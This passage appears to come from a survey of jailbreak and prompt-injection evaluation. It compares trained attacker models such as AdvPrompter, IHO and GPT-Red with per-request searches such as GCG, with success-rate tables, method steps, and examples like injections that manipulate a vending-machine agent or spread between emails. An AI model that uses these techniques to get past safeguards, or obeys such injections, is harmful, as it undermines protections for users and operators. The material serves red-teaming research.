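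In 2024, Paulus and colleagues split 520 harmful requests into 312 for training, 104 for tuning and 104 held out. They trained AdvPrompter against each of six target models and ran GCG from scratch on the training requests. They counted an attack as a success if the response contained no stock refusal phrase.

| Target | GCG, 1 attempt | AdvPrompter, 1 attempt | AdvPrompter, 1 attempt, held-out | AdvPrompter, 10 attempts | AdvPrompter, 10 attempts, held-out |
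|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 99.1% | 56.7% | 33.4% | 93.3% | 87.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 95.4% | 48.7% | 19.5% | 81.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 69.6% | 54.3% | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| Falcon-7B | 100% | 83.7% | 78.8% | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| Pythia-12B | 100% | 89.5% | 80.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.7% | 8.0% | 1.0% | 17.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, warm-started AdvPrompter | 23.7% | 23.4% | 12.5% | 48.4% | 46.1% |

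The warm-started attacker in the last row first learned to imitate suffixes that worked against Vicuna-13B.

Vicuna-7B is the easiest case to interpret because it always chose its most likely next token, so a given prompt either always worked or never did. The per-request optimum was therefore the share of requests with at least one working suffix, and GCG's results put that share between 99.1% and 100%. If the judge was right, AdvPrompter with one attempt fell 42 to 43 percentage points short of the optimum on its training requests.

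Only a little of this seems to come from AdvPrompter's preference for readable text. AutoDAN also looks for readable suffixes, and as a separate search it succeeded on 92.7% of the training requests, 36 points more than AdvPrompter. (AdvPrompter's suffixes read more naturally than AutoDAN's, so its restriction was somewhat tighter.)

Sharing one model across requests can't explain all the loss either. Paulus and colleagues also used AutoDAN to find a single universal suffix, which worked on 63.2% of the held-out requests. AdvPrompter could in principle have learned to write a suffix like that for every request, but it succeeded on only 33.4%. Most of that 30-point difference must come from its training objective, imperfect training or poor generalization.

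With ten attempts, AdvPrompter reached 93.3% on the training requests. Ten GCG runs would have reached between 99.1% and 100%, so the shortfall was only 6 or 7 points. AdvPrompter could evidently write a working suffix for most requests, but not reliably on the first try.

The drop from training to held-out requests also shrank, from 23 points with one attempt to 6 with ten. Some of this drop could reflect harder held-out requests, but Paulus and colleagues ran no separate searches on the held-out set to test this. Their universal suffixes don't show whether those requests were harder, because GCG's success rate fell from 55.2% on the training requests to 36.7% on the held-out ones, while AutoDAN's rose from 53.2% to 63.2%.

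### A tie that hides a large shortfall

On Llama 2, the warm-started AdvPrompter and GCG had nearly equal success rates with one attempt, at 23.4% and 23.7%. This result alone does not show that the amortized attacker is as strong as per-request search.

But the same attacker succeeded on 48.4% of the training requests in ten attempts. The target's responses were deterministic, so any suffix that worked among the ten would also have worked as a single attempt. Working suffixes therefore existed for at least 48.4% of the requests, and both methods were at least about 25 points below the optimum.

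This figure could be too high because AdvPrompter can write up to 30 tokens while GCG normally uses 20, and because ten attempts give the judge more chances to count a failure as a success. Still, Liao and Sun also found that GCG often tests suffixes that work on Llama 2 but doesn't return any of them.

Comparing AdvPrompter's 48.4% in ten attempts with GCG's 23.7% in one is also unfair, this time to GCG. Ten GCG runs could succeed on anywhere from 23.7% of requests, if the same requests failed every time, to 93%, if every request had the same chance of success on each run.

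### Sharing a suffix within one algorithm

GCG and AdvPrompter differ in more than how much they share across requests, but most of the other differences disappear when GCG with a separate suffix for each request is compared with GCG using one universal suffix. Paulus and colleagues found that, on the training requests, sharing one suffix cut GCG's success rate from 99.1% to 55.2% on Vicuna-7B and from 23.7% to 0.3% on Llama 2.

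The search for the universal suffix still used much less computation, taking 5.6 hours on average, compared with 107 hours for 312 separate searches at 20.6 minutes each. Some of the loss may therefore come from the shorter search.

Other comparisons of this kind had different results. Zou and colleagues' universal suffix did better on Llama 2 than their per-request searches. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) uses another gradient-based algorithm to optimize one suffix over 50 requests, and reports success rates comparable to those of per-request suffixes.

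One possible reason is the number of requests the suffix has to cover. Zou and colleagues' suffix covered 25 requests, while Paulus and colleagues measured success on 312. In any case, a universal suffix can't adapt to each request, as a trained attacker model can, so these results are weak evidence of how far such a model must fall short of per-request search.

### Why the sign reverses

The trained attacker does better in the IHO experiments of Limbach and colleagues. The table covers their 60 training and 40 held-out requests, with 512 scored responses per request and a StrongREJECT cutoff of 0.8. It also includes inpainting, IHO's starting point.

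| Target | GCG | Inpainting | IHO | GCG, held-out | Inpainting, held-out | IHO, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 57% | 88% | 80% | 53% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 68% | 87% | 82% | 68% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with detector | – | 33% | 55% | – | 30% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 58% | 73% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0% | 32% | 62% | 0% | 25% | 72% |
| Circuit Breakers with detector | – | 13% | 35% | – | 20% | 57% |
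| Latent adversarial training | 10% | 17% | 55% | 10% | 23% | 45% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 2% | 12% | 57% | 0% | 23% | 53% |

On the undefended Qwen2.5-7B, IHO broke 52 of the 60 training requests and GCG broke 51. Against Circuit Breakers, IHO broke 37 and GCG broke none.

A per-request search that breaks nothing is useless as a reference. GCG's failure probably has to do with its objective, since a suffix can make Circuit Breakers produce the affirmative opening and then only incoherent text. IHO's 62-point lead therefore measures how badly GCG did, but not how close IHO came to the optimum. IHO could have missed working attacks on any of the 23 requests it failed to break.

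Lüdke and colleagues found an even larger reversal with inpainting, which involves no training against the target. It succeeded on 100% of requests to the Circuit Breakers model, while GCG succeeded on 8%. The size of such a lead depends heavily on the judge's cutoff. With 512 attempts, Limbach and colleagues measured a success rate of 83% for inpainting at a cutoff of 0.5 and 32% at 0.8. GCG scored 7% and 0% at the same cutoffs.

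Several other differences between IHO and GCG affect the comparison:

- **Attack space.** GCG only adds a suffix, while IHO writes the whole prompt. IHO's successes don't prove that a working suffix existed, so some of GCG's deficit could come from its narrower attack space.
- **Access.** GCG uses the target's gradients and IHO sees only its responses. This should favor GCG, but it also prevents GCG from attacking the versions with a separate detector.
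- **Judge.** IHO trained on the same judge that scored it, which may inflate its lead, especially on Circuit Breakers.
- **Attempts.** GCG's 512 scored responses came from its last ten or so steps, whose suffixes are nearly identical. IHO's came from separately written attacks, which gives it far more variety for the same count, and the count leaves out its training queries.

None of these differences suggests that an attacker can be shared across requests without loss. The Llama 2 results for AdvPrompter are better evidence of weak per-request search, because both methods added suffixes to the same requests.

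### Success on held-out requests

IHO did better on held-out requests than on its training requests against six of the eight targets. Limbach and colleagues attribute part of this to the held-out requests being slightly easier, since other attacks also did better on them.

Attackers that never trained on either set can serve as a control. Averaged over the eight targets, best-of-N rose from 23% to 28% and inpainting stayed at 36%, while IHO rose from 64% to 70%. These averages show no sign of a generalization gap.

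Forty requests are too few to give a precise estimate for a single target. IHO's 72% success rate against Circuit Breakers has a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 84%. Against latent adversarial training, IHO's success rate fell by 10 points while inpainting's rose by 6. This is weak evidence of a generalization gap, because the standard error of IHO's drop is also about 10 points.

AdvPrompter's large drop on held-out requests is compatible with these results, because the drop on Vicuna-7B shrank from 23 points to 6 when the number of attempts rose from one to ten. With 512 attempts, an attacker can succeed much less often per attempt on new requests and still break nearly as many of them.

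In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) report attack success separately for requests the attacker trained on and requests new to it. They tested two defenses that train a model to treat a disguised request like the plain one, one working on the model's outputs and the other on its internal activations. For each defended model, they used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker on 15 requests, then gave it 40 attempts at each of those requests and each of 85 others.

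| Target and defense | 15 training requests (95% interval) | 85 held-out requests (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning, outputs | 67% (42–85%) | 6% (3–13%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, outputs | 60% (36–80%) | 31% (22–42%) |
| Qwen3-8B, outputs | 20% (7–45%) | 31% (22–42%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, activations | 0% (0–20%) | 14% (8–24%) |

The Phi-4 result is the clearest evidence of a generalization gap in these experiments. An evaluator who tested only new requests would have reported a 6% failure rate for a defense that fails on most of the requests the attacker had practiced on. The other rows show how little 15 requests can establish. Each request changes the measured rate by almost 7 percentage points, and even a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of 20%.

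Shah and colleagues first tried training on 100 requests, but this was less efficient and gave poorer results. Training on more requests should help an attacker generalize, but the shared model then has to learn to handle all of them, and each may get less training. Shah and colleagues give no figures for longer training, so it is unclear whether more training would have improved the attacker.

They also trained attackers for prompt injection, with 100 training examples and 108 held-out ones. The attackers' success fell by at most about 11 points on held-out examples, and in some cases it rose. Every example had the same goal, to make the target begin its answer with a particular word. The attacker therefore has to adapt less from one example to the next, so its success should fall less on new ones.

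### Updating a trained attacker on each request

The closest published experiment to a direct measurement keeps the attacker, the target and the judge the same, and changes only whether the attacker learns during the attack. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Red-TTT*, started from Jailbreak-R1, an attacker that its developers had already trained with reinforcement learning. In one condition its weights stayed frozen for all 120 attempts. In the other, the attacker went through these steps on each request:

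1. The attacker writes a small group of attacks, and the target responds to them.
2. A reward combines two judges' scores with smaller adjustments, so that partial compliance still counts for something.
3. One training step makes the best attacks more likely. The step also includes a few of the best attacks from earlier rounds.
4. The updated attacker writes the next group, until it has used all 120 attempts. Its weights then return to their starting values for the next request.

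The training step gives attack i, with reward rᵢ, the weight

Aᵢ = exp(βrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βrⱼ) − 1/n,

where n is the number of attacks in the step. A positive weight makes an attack more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose four attacks have rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2. With β = 1, their weights are −0.18, −0.05, −0.05 and +0.28, so only the best attack gains. GRPO would have given the two middling attacks a weight of zero. Hu and colleagues raise β during the attack, which concentrates training further on the best attacks, because a single success among the 120 is enough.

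They tested this on 200 requests and also ran PAIR with the same attacker model and number of attempts.

| Target | PAIR | Frozen attacker | Updated on each request | Gain from updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13.0% | 64.5% | 77.0% | 12.5 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.0% | 47.0% | 70.0% | 23.0 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14.0% | 75.5% | 92.5% | 17.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.0% | 58.5% | 76.5% | 18.0 points |

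Whether the frozen attacker is ahead of or behind per-request search depends on which per-request method the evaluator uses as the reference. It is 38 to 62 points ahead of PAIR and 13 to 23 points behind the updated attacker.

The updated attacker's results are a lower bound on what was possible in 120 attempts, so the frozen attacker missed at least 13 to 23 points. Not all of that loss is due to sharing one attacker across requests, because Hu and colleagues used the released version of Jailbreak-R1 and didn't train it against these targets, two of which came out after it did. Updating therefore adapts the attacker to an unfamiliar target as well as to the request.

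Updating also raised the success rate of an ordinary chat model, which had no attack training, by 17 to 23 points. Jailbreak-R1's earlier training gave it a much higher success rate than the chat model when both were frozen, but the two models gained similar amounts from adapting to each request.

The two conditions had the same number of attempts, but updating needs about twice as many calls to the target model, because the target grades its own responses as one of the judges in the reward. The extra calls probably don't explain the gain. In the one case where Hu and colleagues tested larger budgets, the frozen chat model needed about 17 times as many attempts to match the updated one on Llama-3-8B.

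The judge is a more serious concern because the classifier that decides success is also part of the reward. Hu and colleagues confirmed with a separate judge that updating helped, but they checked only the chat model's attacks this way, not Jailbreak-R1's.

The search also depends on getting several details right. For the chat model on Llama-3-8B, updating raised success from 49% to 66%. Success reached only 50% with GRPO's usual weighting and 46% without the attacks saved from earlier rounds. Either result would have suggested that adapting to each request gains almost nothing.

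### Designing a clean test

A clean test would use the same algorithm with and without sharing:

1. Choose one attacker model, attack space, objective and training method, and start every run from the same weights.
2. Train a separate copy of the attacker on each request, and one shared copy on all the training requests together.
3. Give the shared run on R requests as much computation as R separate runs. Then repeat the test with a larger budget. If the difference shrinks, at least part of it came from imperfect training.
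4. Draw the same number of new attempts from the finished attackers on every request, and score them with a judge that played no part in training.
5. Train separate copies on the held-out requests too.

The last step distinguishes poor generalization from a change in difficulty. Suppose the soup test gives these results:

| | Separate attackers | Shared attacker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten training soups | 8 | 7 | 1 |
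| Ten held-out soups | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The shared attacker scores one soup lower than per-request search on the training set and three lower on the held-out set, so the generalization gap is two soups. Comparing only the shared attacker's scores, 7 and 6, would understate the gap as one soup, because the held-out soups happen to be easier.

The evaluator should also compare the results request by request. Suppose that on 60 requests the separate attackers break 42 and the shared one breaks 36, a difference of 10 points. If the evaluator treats these as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference is about −7 to 27 points. If the evaluator knows that only the separate attackers broke eight of the requests and only the shared one broke two, the interval narrows to about 0 to 20 points. Even then, 60 requests are barely enough to detect a gap of this size.

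IHO's one-request and shared versions come close to this design. Halving the one-request version's sampling to 256 attacks per cycle would give both the same number of samples per request. The two versions also use different learning rates and batch sizes, so the evaluator would have to put equal effort into tuning each.

Limbach and colleagues ran the one-request version mostly for a single training cycle, and report no comparison with the shared version on the same requests. Hu and colleagues would need to add a condition in which the attacker trains across requests against the same target, which they mention as a natural extension. No one appears to have published a result of the full test.

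## Adding search to a trained attacker

When Hu and colleagues let a trained attacker keep learning on each request, it gained 13 to 23 points over the frozen attacker. The simplest way to combine training with search is to sample the trained attacker more times.

### More samples from the same attacker

On Vicuna-7B, increasing the number of attempts from one to ten cut AdvPrompter's shortfall on its training requests from about 42 points to 6 or 7. Paulus and colleagues found that success there leveled off at around ten attempts. The base version of Llama 2, which had no attack training, also improved steadily as they drew more suffixes from it, so part of the gain comes from variety alone.

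Extra samples help only if they differ. An attacker that always picks its most likely next token writes the same suffix every time. More randomness gives more variety, but too much makes the suffixes less like those the attacker learned to write.

Like best-of-N, sampling can't recover attacks that the attacker almost never generates. To find those, the evaluator needs a method that uses the target's responses to get closer to a working suffix.

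### Letting the trained attacker propose candidates

AutoDAN, the per-request search for readable suffixes, builds a suffix one token at a time. For each position, it uses the target's gradients and a readability score to shortlist 512 tokens and tests them all on the target. It repeats this about four times, for a total of about 2,048 tests per suffix token.

Paulus and colleagues replaced this shortlist with tokens sampled from AdvPrompter, typically 48 of them. The search then needed no gradients and only one or two rounds per token, or at most about 96 tests. On Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, this "amortized AutoDAN" succeeded at least as often as the original in about a tenth of the time, though the timing comparison covered only 20 requests. AdvPrompter alone, with one attempt, had trailed AutoDAN by 36 points on Vicuna-7B's training requests, so the combination probably recovers most of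 that difference.

The added search takes about 2.3 minutes per request, which barely changes the break-even point against AutoDAN. If all the searches run on the same two GPUs as the training, AdvPrompter's total time, including training, falls below AutoDAN's after about 47 requests, compared with 42 without the added search.

Amortized AutoDAN can only try tokens that AdvPrompter proposes, so the two may miss the same attacks. An evaluator who uses Amortized AutoDAN as the reference for AdvPrompter should therefore also run some searches from scratch.

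### Why starting points from other requests help

A search can also start from a suffix that worked on another request. LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025) studied why this helps in *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*. They compared the target's activations (the numbers its layers compute) with and without an attack. The average difference is a direction in which the attack pushes the model. In GCG runs on Llama 2, this direction barely changed between steps 100 and 500, with a cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. As the runs went on, the attacks pushed the model further away from refusal.

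Attacks on different requests also tend to push the model in similar directions. Much of each search therefore seems to go into suppressing refusal in general, which a suffix found for another request already does.

LeVi and colleagues built a small library of suffixes from 25 requests. The aim is to find the set S of K suffixes that minimizes

averageₓ [ min over a in S of L(x, a) ],

where L is the loss that GCG minimizes. With K = 1, this is a universal suffix. With a larger K, each request can use whichever suffix suits it best. To choose one for a new request, the program computes the loss for every suffix in the library and starts the search from the lowest. This takes one pass through the target per suffix. Across 18 different starting points on Llama 2, a lower initial loss usually meant fewer steps to success, with a median rank correlation of 0.74 per request.

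They then ran GCG on 50 other requests:

| Starting suffix | Llama 2: success | Llama 2: median steps | Vicuna: success | Vicuna: median steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 22% | 340 | 96% | 39 |
| Repeated exclamation marks (GCG's default) | 50% | 185 | 98% | 30 |
| One suffix optimized over many requests | 58% | 197 | 98% | 1 |
| Random choice from 25 suffixes | 78% | 122 | 96% | 12 |
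| Best of 5 suffixes | 98% | 3 | 100% | 6 |
| Best of 25 suffixes | 100% | 2 | 98% | 3 |

On Llama 2, the same library of 25 suffixes gave 78% when the program chose at random and 100% when it chose by loss. The median search took two steps, so many of these searches were almost finished when they began, and the results came mostly from the library rather than the new optimization.

The default start would probably do better with GCG's usual budget. LeVi and colleagues tested 16 changes per step instead of 512, or 8,000 evaluations per request instead of 256,000. They also counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so the 100% success rate may be too high. They warn that good starting points can make the attacks less varied, because a search that ends within a few steps stays close to where it began.

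### GPT-Red: training an attacker to search

In amortized AutoDAN, people wrote the search procedure and the trained model only proposed candidates. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's trained attacker of the same name, which decides for itself what to test and how to use the results. An earlier OpenAI post, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), reported using reinforcement learning for automated attacks on the company's browser agent.

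GPT-Red mainly looks for prompt injections. It gets a scenario instead of a request. Each scenario includes an ordinary task that the target is doing for a user, a harmful goal such as leaking private data, and a place where the attacker may write, such as the body of an email, part of a web page or a local file. That place defines the attack space.

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which the attacker and a group of defender models learn at the same time:

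1. The program picks a scenario and one of the defenders.
2. GPT-Red sees part of the context, usually the user's latest message and the original content at the place it may edit. It drafts attacks and tests them on the defender.
3. GPT-Red submits one final attack. Automatic checks set its reward to 0 if the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach.
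4. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The drafts earn no reward, so they help GPT-Red only if they lead to a better final attack.

GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained against models up to and including GPT-5.5. The training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model in the GPT-5 series.

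To test a draft, GPT-Red saves it to a file and calls a tool that runs the defender on it. The tool returns what the defender did, along with feedback from judge models and often the probabilities of the defender's tokens. GPT-Red can also write programs that run many tests at once. In one example, the defender had to report the first car brand in a message. GPT-Red wrote a script that sent five versions of an attack five times each. Four versions made the defender report the wrong brand every time, and the fifth did so once. GPT-Red then submitted one of the four. In another example, it worked out a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing the possible values.

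### Shared skill and separate searches

An ordinary amortized attacker draws its attack from π(a | x), so the attack depends only on the request x. GPT-Red draws its final attack from π(a | x, h), where h is the record of the drafts it has tested and the target's responses. GPT-Red is amortized because training adjusts one set of weights to do well across all scenarios. It also runs a per-request search, because during a test the weights stay fixed and it adapts to the scenario by adding to h. PAIR has the same structure, but its attacker model was not trained to attack.

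The record h can raise the highest average success rate a shared attacker can reach. In the earlier example with three hidden system prompts, each prompt made a different style of attack work, and no attacker could average more than 0.37 with one attempt. Suppose the attacker can first test each style once, then submits the style most likely to succeed given the results. Its final attack succeeds with an average probability of 0.67, compared with 0.80 if it knew the system prompt.

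Those three tests also use three calls to the target, and a fair comparison with best-of-N has to count them. Wallace and colleagues made such a comparison at equal numbers of calls, using a frozen model without refusal training as the attacker instead of GPT-Red. The attacker either made independent attempts or used the testing tool to revise its attack after each response. Revising succeeded more often, and its lead grew as the number of calls rose. Since the attacker's weights were the same in both conditions, the difference comes from the feedback.

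Training adds to this. With the same tool and the same number of calls, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5. GPT-Red also tended to make more calls.

### Results on held-out scenarios

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a 2025 public competition in which people wrote prompt injections. Neither the scenarios nor their goals were in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of the scenarios and the human attackers on 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

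GPT-5.5's results help explain the difference. When the model had to write a single attack without testing it, it did about as well as the humans. It did much better with the testing tool, and GPT-Red with the tool did better still. The comparison lacks GPT-Red without the tool, which would show how much of its success comes from skill it can apply immediately and how much from searching. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

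In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 tried to get a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini to leak data in ten held-out scenarios. Each attacker could move between scenarios and carry lessons from one to the next. The two made similar progress on the easier scenarios over three runs each. GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to break harder ones, so in this test training mattered most where the search was difficult.

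GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first tested its messages on a simulation of the agent, then applied what it had found to the real one. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 as well, and to cancel another customer's order. An evaluator can therefore sometimes search on a copy of a system and save the live system for the final attack, if the copy is close enough.

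### Fitting the attack to the target

A shared attacker may also have to handle several targets. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender that was also learning, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as Tava's attackers did. Training against many defenders with different strengths gave the attacker an incentive to find each one's weaknesses.

An early version of GPT-Red was trained against nine frozen models, and the attacks it found against each model were tried on the other eight. Many did not transfer well, so the attacker had learned to fit its attacks to the specific model it was attacking. An evaluator who reuses attacks saved from one model to test another could therefore miss weaknesses that a new search would find.

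Self-play produces a good general attacker, but an evaluator usually wants the best response to one fixed target. Wallace and colleagues also tried training only the attacker. They report, without giving figures, that these attackers did better mainly against the defender they had trained on, did worse against others, and were more likely to repeat one strategy. Training only the attacker may still give a higher lower bound on a single model's exploitability, as long as the evaluator watches for a loss of variety in the attacks.

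### Reading the result on GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks generated by GPT-Red. When GPT-Red then attacked GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios, with the testing tool, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. OpenAI reports a 0.05% success rate for direct prompt injections, which arrive in the chat itself. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also notes that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often than direct ones.

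These rates are averages over attempts, so they don't measure the share of scenarios that GPT-Red can break. An average of 4% could come from a few scenarios that GPT-Red breaks every time or from many that it breaks occasionally. OpenAI describes the 84% against GPT-5.1 as a share of scenarios, so the drop from 84% to below 4% may partly reflect a different way of counting.

On the other hand, each attempt in the competition scenarios already comes from a search on GPT-5.6, so a 4% success rate is more reassuring than the same rate would be for untested attacks. OpenAI also ran this test without the additional safeguards on its deployed models, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often.

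The more serious problem is that GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red, while GPT-Red had trained only against older models and could adapt to GPT-5.6 only through its drafts. A low attack success rate could therefore mean that GPT-5.6 resists injections in general or that it resists only those in GPT-Red's style.

Wallace and colleagues ran several held-out tests that help to separate these explanations:

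- **Stronger attacks.** They ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. This shows some ability to handle harder attacks, but from the same attacker.
- **New tasks.** They kept one dataset from each area out of training, along with the whole area of agentic coding, where the model works with files and software tools. Improvement here can't come from memorizing the training scenarios.
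- **Human attacks.** They reran the attacks that people had written for the competition. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, apart from one that the judge had wrongly counted as a success.

Across the held-out attacks, datasets and areas, GPT-5.6's resistance rose during training to between just over 50% and 89%. These failure rates are much higher than 4%, partly because the sets contain attacks that had succeeded before. Errors in labels and scoring also keep any model from reaching 100% on some tests. The rise is still good evidence that the training carried over to new situations.

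The human attacks are the best evidence that GPT-5.6 has learned more than GPT-Red's style, because GPT-Red did not write them. But nobody revised them after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded. Nasr and colleagues found that some defenses stopped nearly all of a benchmark's fixed attacks but failed against an adaptive search.

Practice more easily explains gains on one known kind of attack. An early version of GPT-Red found that text imitating the target's own reasoning could make the target treat the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. On one benchmark, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. This improvement fixes a serious weakness, but it is little evidence of resistance to attacks that are new to both models. OpenAI also reports that general capabilities did not suffer, so GPT-5.6 does not seem to have become safer just by doing less.

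### What a newly trained attacker would add

Paulus and colleagues ran a small version of the missing test in 2024. They used AdvPrompter to write 2,000 attacks, trained each target to refuse them, and then attacked the targets again. The success rates below are for one attempt on requests outside the training set.

| Target | Before the target's training | After, same attacker | After, attacker trained further |
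|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 43.3% | 0.9% | about 14% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.7% | 0.0% | about 20% |

The last column is approximate. Paulus and colleagues report that, after further training, AdvPrompter was roughly a third as effective against the hardened targets as it had been against the originals. An evaluator who used only the attacker from before that training would have concluded that Vicuna-7B's failure rate had fallen by a factor of almost 50, when the better estimate was about three.

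The same ratio may not hold for GPT-5.6. AdvPrompter wrote its suffixes without testing them, while GPT-Red can adjust to a new target during the attack, so its results should go out of date more slowly. GPT-5.6 also trained on a much wider range of attacks than Paulus and colleagues' targets did. But Wallace and colleagues' self-play runs give a reason to expect some recovery, because the attacker's success dropped whenever the defender learned to resist its current strategy and rose again when the attacker found another.

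A direct test would be to continue training GPT-Red against a frozen GPT-5.6, then compare the old and new attackers on held-out scenarios with the same number of target calls. If the new attacker also stayed below 4%, the case for a real gain would be much stronger. If it reached 20%, the difference would measure how much the old attacker had missed.

A new attacker can also find weaknesses that the old one wasn't trained to look for. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI trained attackers in the style of GPT-Red with the added goal of making the target repeat the injection in its own output. The attackers found injections that could spread from one email to the next or copy themselves into files. The vulnerable models in the reported examples were GPT-5.5 and a model based on GPT-5.4 mini, and OpenAI has seen no such attacks outside its training environments. Adding a goal changes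 what counts as a success, so these findings reveal a different weakness and don't correct the earlier success rates.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which followed GPT-5.6, with jailbreaks from earlier testing and with its latest internal attackers. Rerunning the old jailbreaks shows whether known weaknesses have returned, and the newer attackers are more likely to find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed.

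## Deciding when the cheap attacker is enough

The attacks that an amortized attacker misses matter only if they could change a decision. An evaluator may want to show that a model is breakable, rank several models, follow one model over time, or claim that a model is robust. Only the robustness claim requires a bound on the missed attacks.

### Showing that a model is breakable

The amortized attacker sets a lower bound on how many requests are breakable, and a stronger attacker can only raise it. Suppose a developer will hold back a model if more than 5% of requests are breakable, and the amortized attacker breaks 90 of 1,000. That is already above the threshold, so a per-request search would use more compute without changing the decision. If the amortized attacker breaks only 20, the evaluator has learned much less, because a search might well break another 31 and bring the total above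 5%.

The judge has to be right about the 90 responses it flagged. If half of them are harmless, the confirmed rate is 4.5%, and it is again unclear whether the amortized attacker is enough. The evaluator should read the 90 responses before running hundreds of searches, because reading them takes far less effort.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strong the evidence from a single confirmed failure is. If a testing procedure wrongly reports a failure 1% of the time, a reproduced failure is up to 100 times as likely when the model can produce the harmful output as when it can't. When failures are rare, a test that finds nothing barely changes the odds that the model can fail, because even a model that can fail would usually pass.

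A single failure doesn't show how often the model fails, though. In one of Kaur's examples, an evaluator sends 520 prompts to a model whose failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. If exactly one answer is harmful, that is evidence for the lower rate, by about seven to one, because a rate of 1% would produce about five harmful answers on average.

### Ranking models and checkpoints

An attacker with a large shortfall can still rank models correctly if the shortfall is similar for every model. Suppose model A has an exploitability of 60% and model B 50%. An attacker that falls 30 points short on both measures 30% and 20%, and ranks them correctly. If it falls 30 points short on A but only 10 on B, it measures 30% and 40%, and wrongly ranks B as more exploitable. The order is correct as long as the two shortfalls differ by less than the two exploitabilities do.

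*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attacks that use very little compute rank models in the same order as compute-heavy ones. The compute-heavy reference combined six attacks: GCG, PAIR, AmpleGCG, a suffix search called BEAST, a genetic algorithm called AutoDAN (different from the readable-suffix search of the same name), and a set of human-written templates. Together these tried 727 prompts per request, and a request counted as broken if any of them worked. Across 33 open models and 300 requests, this came to more than 7 million attempts.

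They compared the reference with three cheap attacks:

- Direct prompting sends the unaltered request and takes one response.
- Prefilling writes the first words of the target's reply and lets the target continue.
- An embedding-space attack adjusts the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. No user could type the result, but gradient descent can find it quickly.

The reference took 1,731 seconds per request on an H100 GPU. Direct prompting and prefilling each took about one second, and the embedding attack took about five. At those speeds, testing one model on all 300 requests takes six days with the reference and five minutes with direct prompting.

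Direct prompting, the attack that takes the least compute, came closest to the reference ranking. Across model families, its rank correlation with the reference was 0.94, where 1 means an identical order, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two attacks. Its Kendall's τ, another measure of rank agreement, was 0.83, which means that about one pair of models in 12 is in the wrong order if no models tie. Most of those pairs are probably similar models, which evaluators often need to tell apart.

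Direct prompting ranked models well even though it usually succeeded on less than 5% of requests. Its success rate is therefore a very poor estimate of exploitability, and ranking models by it requires enough requests to tell small rates apart. If a model answers 2% of direct requests, a test with 20 requests has a 67% chance of finding no failures, while a test with 300 has a 0.2% chance. Beyer and colleagues found that direct prompting gave the best rankings with 50 or more requests and that the embedding attack did better with fewer. They expect the number of requests needed to rise as models become more robust.

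The same method can help a developer choose among checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Beyer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the Circuit Breakers defense for between 1 and 300 steps. Direct prompting again matched the reference's ranking better than the other two attacks. A developer could use direct prompting to pick a few promising checkpoints and run compute-heavy attacks only on those. But if the developer keeps selecting for refusals of plain requests, direct prompting may stop predicting how well the model resists disguised ones.

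The only trained attacker in the study, AmpleGCG, was part of the reference, not one of the three low-compute attacks. The results show that a weak attack can rank models well, but not that an amortized attacker will.

### Can trained attackers rank models?

Limbach and colleagues compared IHO with other attacks, including AmpleGCG, which they did not retrain for each target. With 512 attempts per request, AmpleGCG broke 23% of the training requests on Qwen2.5-7B, 8% on Qwen2.5-32B and 2% on Llama-3-8B. It broke none on the other five targets, all of which had some added defense. IHO's success rate on those five ranged from 35% to 62%. An evaluator who ran only AmpleGCG could not have told which defense was weakest.

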